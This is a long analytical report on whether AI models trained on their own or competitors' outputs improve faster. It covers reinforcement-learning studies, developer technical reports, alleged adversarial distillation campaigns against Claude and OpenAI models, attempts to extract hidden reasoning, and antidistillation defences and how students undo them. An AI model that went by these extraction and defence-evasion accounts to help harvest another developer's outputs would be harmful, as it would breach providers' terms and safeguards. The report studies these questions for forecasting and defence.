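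In mathematics, coding and questions about images, trained models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights did better than the original models at the first attempt, but the originals caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics and science test, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

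Lucky guesses could account for some of the original models' successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the original model had solved, and found at least one valid argument in five of the six clear cases. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is much harder because a program must pass a set of tests.

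If this result holds generally, each round of training narrows the range of solutions that the next round's amplification can find, much as model collapse removes rare cases. The loop would then make a model's best work easier to obtain without improving it. Distillation from a stronger model avoided this limit. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts tested.

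Several later studies dispute or qualify this conclusion:

- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and beat the original model in most cases even at very large k. On AIME 2025, its model solved every problem that the original or a conventionally trained model solved, plus three more.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that looks up information. With 64 attempts per problem, training made five problems newly solvable and lost one. Adding a reward for exploration gave four gains and three losses, though the two runs did not use the same compute.
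- *What Broke & Why* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues. Its training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved in 64 attempts by about three.

The gains in the first two studies are only a few problems each, so sampling luck could account for some of them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger change in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it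 by 0.5. A very small amount of outside help was therefore enough to make more problems learnable.

Their result supports part of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, since the improvement depended on a teacher. A leading developer has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it would need another source of first solutions, such as STaR's hints, AlphaProof's easier variants of a problem or rStar-Math's step-by-step search.

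### What compute, verifiers and new problems can change

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still solve it with more attempts. As Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, though this would take impractically long. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. By the figures used earlier, a typical large model needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to find one solution, so the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 would cover about 4,500 such problems. A leading developer can therefore explore much further than the academic experiments did, some of which used models no larger than 8 billion weights.

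That search needs an extremely accurate verifier. If one attempt in a million is correct and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a million, half of the kept solutions are wrong. Proof checkers and programs that score exact constructions can be accurate enough. Chen and colleagues credit such a scoring program for the success of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new mathematical constructions by generating programs and keeping the best. Reviews by models or people are far less accurate, so extra compute extends the loop much further in formal mathematics than in subjects that depend on judgement.

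New problems can also extend the loop. In several systems in the same survey, one copy of a model poses problems near the limit of another copy's ability, without human examples. This works well where a program can check the answers. But the copy that poses problems tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn a reward, and the other copy then runs short of new things to learn.

Some limits remain however much compute a developer has. A closed loop gets no new facts about the world, and one argument in the survey is that its output degrades if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Fine-tuning on traces may fail to teach certain procedures that a model can carry out step by step, according to another study in the survey. Developers can avoid a fully closed loop by keeping human data, running experiments or collecting user feedback. Chen and colleagues found no established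 estimate of how much outside information a loop needs.

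## Evidence from how developers train their own models

Most of the loops in these experiments ran on small models, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Technical reports, in which companies describe how they built a model, are evidence of whether developers use the data loop in released models. They often cover methods in detail but include much less on how far each method contributed.

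### GLM-4.5 and other reasoning models

*GLM-4.5* (2025), by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is one of the more detailed accounts. The model has 355 billion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 23 trillion tokens over several stages. Its developers used text written by models at several points in training.

Late in this process, Zhipu collected questions and answers in mathematics, science and competitive programming from web pages and books, and had a reasoning model write out the reasoning behind the answers. It also added a large number of synthetic records of AI agents using tools. Zhipu doesn't name the reasoning model. If it came from another company, this stage was ordinary distillation from an existing teacher and is not evidence of a loop.

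Zhipu relied on its own models for post-training. It trained three specialist versions, for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, first on a small set of examples with long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained the base model on millions of the specialists' answers, so that one model acquired all three sets of skills. DeepSeek had made its Dev3 model in much the same way.

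Several verifiers filtered these answers. They removed repetitive and truncated answers, checked correctness where a question had an objective answer, and used reward models for the rest. For agent tasks, they checked that the work ended in the expected state. Removing the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved mathematics and science results by 2–4%, even though the model trained on half as much data. Having the specialists answer each remaining prompt four times added another 1–2%.

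Zhipu used an explicit data loop to train a model on agent tasks. Reinforcement learning on these tasks is slow, so once it had plateaued or reached a set number of steps, the developers replaced the original starting examples with answers from the improved model. They trained a new starting model on those answers and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. This is strong evidence that a developer has used the loop in a released model, but Zhipu's description omits the number of rounds and the gain from each, so forecasters cannot use it to choose between steady and shrinking retention.

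Zhipu also found a way to use problems that a model almost never solves. In experiments on a smaller model, reinforcement learning on moderately difficult problems plateaued. Progress resumed when the developers switched to problems that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. A problem with a 1% success rate would usually meet both conditions. If each training step gives the model 16 attempts at such a problem, as DeepSeek's did, about 15% of steps will include a success and so produce a learning signal. The developers used the extra inference to find suitable problems, all of which had verified answers.

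The loop may be harder to observe in later models. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on Zhipu's next major version, contrasts the repeated self-distillation in GLM-4.5 with new algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long agent tasks. If developers replace separate rounds with continuous training, outsiders will not be able to track the loop by counting rounds.

Other developers use similar methods. Alibaba used partly trained Qwen3 models to generate training data for the mode that answers without long reasoning, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *ChatGPT Grovels, Qwen3 Takes on DeepSeek-R1, Johnson & Johnson Reveals AI Strategy*. The survey *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* identifies practices common to nearly all the open-weight models it covers, and gives extensive training on curated reasoning traces before reinforcement learning as a prime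 example of how developers shape a model's reasoning.

In June 2026, by contrast, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". A developer can therefore build a reasoning model without using another model's traces, as DeepSeek had also done with R1-Zero. Microsoft credits self-distillation, along with its training recipe and better infrastructure, with keeping reinforcement learning going for thousands of steps, so MAI-Thinking-1 still learned from its own outputs. Its training may also have taken more compute than it would have with another model's traces.

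### Rephrased web pages

Some developers also generate text for pretraining. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Earlier datasets had improved quality by discarding about 90% of the archive, which left too little text for long training runs. Nvidia's researchers kept more of it and had a language model rephrase some of the pages. The resulting dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, roughly 2 trillion of them rephrased.

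The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, including 7.2 trillion from this dataset. It scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.5 points higher on average across ten tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rephrased text, because the researchers had also improved the quality classifiers and relaxed the filtering rules.

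Generating this much text takes relatively little compute. By the figures used earlier, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 3 × 10²² FLOP to write 2 trillion tokens, about 4% of the compute needed to train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. But rephrasing isn't amplification, because the model restates what a page already contains and doesn't have to solve anything. A much stronger model would therefore probably not write much more useful paraphrases. Nemotron-CC is good evidence that trillions of tokens of synthetic text can be useful, but weak evidence that better models produce better successors this way.

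### A habit that spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI publishes less about its training data. The system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, introduces the data as "diverse datasets" (OpenAI's *GPT-5*). An unusual fault in later models revealed more about this data.

Starting with GPT-5.1, each new generation of OpenAI's models more noticeably mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates the cause. According to a summary by The Deep Feed (2026), training had rewarded a playful style for a "Nerdy" personality setting. The creatures then became more common without that setting too, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI's later fine-tuning data included answers from reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.5's data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres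 and pigeons.

The creatures are evidence that what models wrote during reinforcement learning became training data, and that a habit could pass through this data into a newer model. They don't show whether the same data made the newer model more capable.

Research on model collapse describes how rare habits tend to disappear by chance, but this case also shows that a habit the grader happens to favour will spread. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, the grader accepts those answers 1.5 times as often as others, and each student copies the mix of accepted answers exactly. The share rises to 1.5% after one round, 7% after five and 37% after ten. A useful habit, such as checking a result before giving it, could spread in the same way. A filter that checks only whether answers are correct would not remove either habit.

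### When GPT models began to reason aloud

Outsiders can also look for signs of training data in how a model behaves. In a 2025 study of OpenAI's models, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'knowledge distillation' directory*, the machine-learning researcher Pratyush Maini asked why non-reasoning models had started "thinking out loud" in their answers. The study covers June 2023 to August 2025, and Maini treats the change as a sign that reasoning data had entered the models' training.

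Its title refers to the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. When a user asks for it, a chatbot may claim that it exists, print a horse or a fish, retract its answer and try again, sometimes many times. Such self-correction is rare in published human writing, because authors fix their mistakes before publication, but common in reasoning traces. Frequent self-correction in a model meant to answer directly suggests that its training data included traces or text derived from them.

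There are other possible explanations. Users and researchers have posted many reasoning traces online since late 2024, so a developer could have collected some by accident. Reinforcement learning can also produce self-correction without any examples to copy, as it did in R1-Zero. The ability may also come from ordinary pretraining. AMD's *Pretraining Just Got Smarter* (2025) describes how Essential AI found that a model with 7 billion weights could reflect on its reasoning in mathematics, code, logic and language after only 198 billion tokens of pretraining.

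This last explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because OpenAI's 2023 models almost certainly trained on far more text than that. The models may have had the ability to reflect for years before they began to do so unprompted, but something in later training would still have had to bring it out. Reasoning data is a plausible cause.

Even if Maini's interpretation is right, the change in behaviour reveals little about how much reasoning data was used. Hu and colleagues' student model learned the habit from only 920 traces. Training on a few thousand traces might look similar from outside to training on a few trillion tokens of them, although only the second would be a large investment in the data loop.

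### How much compute goes to generating data

The loop equation depends on how much inference developers use to produce training data, and there is little public evidence on this. DeepSeek used about 3% of R1's GPU-hours to create training data, but most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, which also consists largely of generating attempts at problems. Dean's compute forecast includes a guess that 20% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to synthetic data.

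Zhipu's disclosures allow a rough comparison of the compute used to train GLM-4.5 with the compute used to generate the specialists' answers. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training on 23 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the specialists' "millions" of answers were 5 million, with 10,000 tokens each and one attempt in four accepted, writing them would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the training compute. Searching for hard problems could take more, about 0.7% for 512 attempts of the same length at each of 100,000 problems.

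These estimates leave out the attempts generated during reinforcement learning itself, which may be the largest item. The developers call the speed of generating them "a persistent bottleneck", and they run the model at lower numerical precision during this stage to speed it up. For agent tasks, they assign some chips only to generating attempts and others only to updating the weights. The company therefore knows how the chips are divided, but it doesn't include this in its description of the system.

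Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* raises the related question of whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. The answer can completely change an estimate of software progress.

Suppose a developer trains a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger model, itself trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, wrote the data using another 10²⁴. The small model performs as well as an old one that took 10²⁶ FLOP:

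| Compute counted for the small model | Total (FLOP) | Apparent gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10× |
| Its own training and generating the data | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.1× |
| Both of these and training the larger model | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | 0.9× |

The first row gives the right figure for a developer that already has the larger model and wants to know how much compute the next small one will take. The last row is closer to what a takeoff model needs if the developer trained the larger model mainly to produce data. If the larger model also served customers or trained many students, only part of its compute should count toward each student, but outsiders rarely know enough to work out that share.

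### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Developers publish more about the research loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports how much the company's Claude models contribute to their own development:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 |
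| Code added per engineer per day | Baseline in 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small AI model | About 3× in May 2025 | About 52× in April 2026 |
| Cases where Claude's next research step beat the human's | 51% for the best model in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

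Some of these figures overstate the effect on research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is almost certainly higher than the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. The last row comes from 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

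None of these figures isolates the data loop. A few hundred lines of code can control a process that generates trillions of tokens, and whether Claude or a person wrote those lines would barely affect the 80% and would not change the strength of the data loop. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of Claude's training data that earlier Claude models wrote.

Claude's speed-up of the training code in this test rose from 3× to 52× in less than a year, so newer models are much better at this kind of research task. The test doesn't show why they improved, since better training methods would produce this result and so would training on millions of successful coding attempts by earlier models.

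The loops also have different bottlenecks. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a constraint as Claude writes more code, but the data loop needs no human reviewer when tests can check the answers. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of the code Claude writes is for such tests.

One of its experiments illustrates how much automated research depends on having a score. Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

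### The missing comparison

To measure how much generated data contributed to a leading model, a developer would have to train a second version without it. No lab publishes the results of such a run. Zhipu's tests compared different selections of generated answers, and Nvidia's comparison changed several things at once. Microsoft's model differs from its competitors in too many ways to attribute any gap between them to its lack of inherited traces.

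Without generated data, a developer would also use the freed chips for something else, such as a longer pretraining run, so the relevant comparison is with a run that has that extra compute. If generating data takes 20% of compute, as Dean guessed, stopping would leave 25% more for everything else, an increase of about 0.1 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

A company that keeps spending a fifth of its compute on synthetic data presumably expects the data to be worth at least roughly 0.1 orders of magnitude. The illustrative loop gained 0.7 orders of magnitude in its first round, so even heavy spending on synthetic data is compatible with a much weaker loop.

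Testing for compounding would require another pair of training runs. A developer could train the same base model once on data from its newest model and once on an equal amount from the model before it, using the same problems and the same filter. If the newer teacher's advantage carried through to the student, and did so again in the next generation, the loop would be compounding. Companies' published results for successive generations don't isolate this effect, because the data, algorithms and amount of compute all change together.

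## Evidence from models trained on other developers' outputs

Developers sometimes train on the outputs of competitors' models, which AI companies forbid in their terms of use and call adversarial distillation. This gives forecasters a natural experiment, because the copier gets text from a stronger model but not its weights, its training data or the research behind it. Copiers should catch up quickly if most of a model's ability can be learned from its outputs. If distillation alone could also take a copier past the original model, at least one should have overtaken it by now.

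### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The two larger campaigns concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to grade answers, which made it a verifier for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

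The numbers grew during the year. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, beginning in early July, to obtain reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

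In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of making distillation the core of their AI development, and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The models it lists for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence permits such training. Fable 5 became generally available in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was already out by 22 July, so any Fable 5 data probably arrived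 in the last weeks of K3's training.

DeepSeek had denied a similar accusation about R1 the year before. According to Scientific American, the company told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages and would have absorbed any AI-written text in them. Outside researchers defended Kimi K3 in July, citing a lack of evidence for copying and, in some cases, the model's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

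### How much the copied data could explain

Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, estimates that the campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples, so he thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He still doesn't consider it a crucial factor in what Chinese models can do.

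By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of what Dean guessed OpenAI had generated for training in 2024. Generating 400 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP at the typical rate used earlier, or roughly 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Claude may need several times more compute per token, but either way the copier saves only a modest amount of inference compute. The copier benefits more from access to a teacher model it could not have trained.

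The amount of data is also a poor measure of what a student model learns. Hu and colleagues' student model learned a new way of working from 920 traces, although Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible for a new model. However, Lambert also notes that fitting another model's outputs into a training process is itself a research problem.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the opposing view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It mainly argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in copying unless it helped them. This is a fair reason to believe that copying helps, but it doesn't show how much. The think tank also notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would devoting scarce chips to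 commercially useful skills.

CNAS acknowledges that outsiders cannot compare training runs with and without the copied data, because they lack the model and the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning. To find out how much protection this gives, it ran its own controlled version of the experiment and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026.

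The teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores at the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

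| Benchmark and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Exact traces were clearly better. After reinforcement learning, their advantage was 9.8 points on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro. The students had been trained on defence, so some of the skill carried over, though only to a related task.

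The students' own reinforcement learning contributed more than the choice of training text, adding 12.3 points to the summary student's score on ExploitBench and 29.1 points on SEC-bench Pro. The order also reversed when the students had only about 16,000 tokens to reason in, with the summary student scoring 18.0% on ExploitBench and the trace student 13.6%. This is probably because students pick up wordiness from raw traces, which Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) also observe in *Compress-Distill*.

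These scores aren't enough to calculate retention, which also requires the scores of the teacher and the starting model. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact reasoning limits how much ability leaks out, and it plans to repeat the test with other student models and training methods.

Other results suggest that students can still learn a good deal from a model whose reasoning traces are hidden. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions without its reasoning traces. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 7% to 18% after learning from the actions of a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the score to 35%. When trained on visible outputs and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same student reached 48% on AppWorld and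 rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs.

The two studies are compatible. Actions and summaries can teach a weak student a great deal, and exact traces add more for a student with enough inference compute to use them. A small model starting at 7% has much more to gain from any competent teacher than a model a few months behind the leader, so the increases in *CoT-Proxy* are a poor guide to how quickly a major developer could catch up.

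### Making outputs less useful for training

A developer can also alter the text itself. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that changes how the teacher picks each token, favouring fairly probable tokens that would push a student's training in the wrong direction. In a talk of the same title, one of the researchers gave an example in which the teacher solved 80% of problems. At that teacher accuracy, the altered traces reduced the accuracy of a student trained on them from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked normal, with occasional oddities such as computer-protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

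He expected that a copier could get around the defence by filtering the data. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that adapts, because the qualities that help a customer also help an imitator. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that the student can also undo such defences through reinforcement learning. Poisoned traces can delay a follower that lacks reinforcement learning, but one that has it can use a verifier to train away much of the damage.

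O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning because people who run AI agents need it to notice when an agent is going astray.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones at the end of 2026, after about two years of alleged copying. This is consistent with the idea that copying transfers existing ability without adding to it. But the same companies also had fewer chips, which would hold them back whether or not they copied.

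A small model with invented numbers separates the two effects. It measures the gap between a leader and a follower in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The leader gains g a year, the follower gains h from its own work, and copying closes the gap at a rate k:

change in gap per year = g − h − k × gap

If the leader keeps moving, the gap settles at (g − h)/k. With g = 1, h = 0.6 and k = 0.8, it settles at 0.5, which is six months of the leader's progress. Starting from there:

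| Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps advancing | Copies and does its own work | Stays at 0.5 |
| Keeps advancing | Does its own work, but defences stop 90% of the copying | Reaches 0.85 after a year |
| Keeps advancing | Only copies | Grows towards 1.25, or 15 months |
| Pauses | Copies and does its own work | Closes in about 8 months, then the follower leads |
| Pauses | Only does its own work | Closes in 10 months, then the follower leads |
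| Pauses | Only copies | Halves about every 10 months but never closes |

Copying alone never takes the follower past the leader, however large k is, but it keeps the follower close and so affects how many developers would have near-frontier systems during a takeoff. A takeoff model that follows only the leading company can leave out copying when estimating speed, but a forecast of how much time a pause would gain has to include it.

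*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), by the pseudonymous tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer, divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and help from American models. In the paper's table, stopping all copying during a pause delays the follower by only about two months, because most of its progress is homegrown. The delay would be longer if much of the progress that looks homegrown actually depends on American models. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of either part.

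A copier could raise the frontier most directly by applying reinforcement learning to the copied skills, as in OpenAI's experiment. Once a follower's student model can occasionally solve a problem, the follower can run the data loop on the student's own attempts and no longer needs a teacher. Lambert stresses that this stage requires the model's own generations and that producing them takes most of the compute, so copied text cannot substitute for chips. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, likewise attributes a student's ability partly to the number of outputs obtained and partly to the compute available for training.

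A follower can also combine teachers. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 60% on science, and another scores 60% and 80%. A student that reaches 90% of the better score in each subject gets 72% on both. That is a higher average than either teacher's 70%, though the student leads in neither subject. The US agencies say Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model.

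Lambert's example of a student model overtaking its teacher comes from Anthropic. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus. The teachers may have been newer, unreleased versions of Opus, in which case Sonnet overtook the released Opus but not its teacher. A competitor can distill only from models a company makes available, so it starts behind by at least the delay between training and release.

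One reader of Lambert's essay pointed out that Chinese developers also publish their methods and models, which American companies can use. If copying frees a follower's researchers and chips to invent better methods, it could advance the frontier through the research loop, even though the copied data contributes nothing new.

### Restrictions on access and chips

Restrictions on access mainly reduce k. In October 2026 Anthropic estimated that its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). In OpenAI's November tests, AI attackers that adapted their approach had an average success rate of 54.0% at obtaining reasoning from earlier questions against GPT-6 Astra's original protections, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's. On the day it published these figures, OpenAI banned using its models to grade or filter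 data for competing models and required approval for services that resell access.

The restrictions may do less harm to companies that already have copied data than to those that don't. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer's model has acquired a skill, others can freely distil from that model. Openly released models will remain available as teachers whatever American companies do, though they will fall behind as newer models improve.

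Chip controls reduce h and can also reduce k, because a follower needs compute to train on whatever it copies. Anthropic uses this to argue for stricter controls. CNAS describes copying as partly a response to the controls, since American data centres generate the text and Chinese developers keep their own chips for other uses. Lambert agrees that any developer can get more compute by buying outputs. He thinks preventing distillation completely is almost impossible and restricting chips would have much more effect.

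The loop equation supports him on the second point. A follower that loses its teacher can still amplify its own model, though this takes more inference and each round is slower. A follower without enough chips can't do this or large-scale reinforcement learning, and it remains dependent on what others have already discovered.

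## Dividing the credit between self-generated data and human research

When a company trains on a stronger competitor's outputs, its next model scores higher for the same training compute. An analyst who compares scores with compute would record this as better software, just as if the company's researchers had invented a better algorithm. Takeoff models have the same ambiguity because they calculate r, the returns to software research, as if all software progress came from research effort.

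### How analysts measure software progress

Because software efficiency can't be observed directly, analysts find two models that are about equally capable, estimate the training compute of each, and attribute the difference to software. Measured software progress is therefore whatever compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data quality and training techniques as software progress, although people often call the total "algorithmic progress".

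Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 230 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. In a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led that work, gave a new best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes post-training.

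The range is wide because both common methods are weak. The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and Ho accepts that this could have made its growth rate up to nine times too fast. The other method fits a trend line through models that reached the same score with less and less compute, and a few outliers can ruin the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

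Even a tenfold gain per year is hard to explain with known algorithms. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3, so the estimate implies a total gain of about a millionfold, and Ho doesn't think the two designs differ nearly that much. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including synthetic data, and from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute.

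Some estimates also measure catch-up progress, which a takeoff model doesn't need. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, defines this as the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how much better software would make the best models at a given amount of compute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he found a median catch-up rate of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 57. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove the result. Without them, Scher still got 16 and 44, but he agreed that newer models may have been trained more heavily for the benchmarks.

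Distillation speeds up catch-up, so a forecaster who uses a catch-up rate as the frontier rate counts copying as research.

### The teacher's compute

Ho warns that analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. His example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of about 33 times. Including BERT's own training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, which eliminates the gain.

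If a developer always leaves out the same proportion of its compute, the estimated level of software efficiency is wrong but its growth rate is right. If the proportion left out rises, the growth rate is overstated. For example, if uncounted compute rises from 10% to 100% of counted compute over two years, total compute grows 1.8 times as much as counted compute. A measured software gain of 100 times over those two years should then be 55 times, which lowers the yearly gain from 10 times to 7.4 times.

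Uncounted compute could explain half of a tenfold yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, only if the ratio of total to counted compute grew by a factor of 3.2 every year. After three years, the developer would be using 32 times as much compute as analysts thought. A leading developer could hardly hide that much for long, but a follower could if it distilled from a competitor's model, because the compute used to train the teacher would be the competitor's.

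Better cost accounting also cannot settle who deserves credit when the teacher is an amplified version of the developer's own model. DeepSeek's traces cost so little compared with its base model that including them barely changes the total cost, yet they gave the student most of its reasoning skill.

The loop may also include models that look like ordinary starting points. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg (2025) write that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 built on the previous base model, V2.5. DeepSeek then built the released R1 on V3. An analyst who compares V2.5 with V3 and attributes the whole improvement to V3's design would credit DeepSeek's engineers with the early R1's contribution.

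Ho adds that effective compute stops working as a measure for distilled models. A developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that run's ability with less compute, but not to exceed it with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. An amplified teacher can lift that limit, in which case forecasts of frontier ability should include the gain.

### Data or model design

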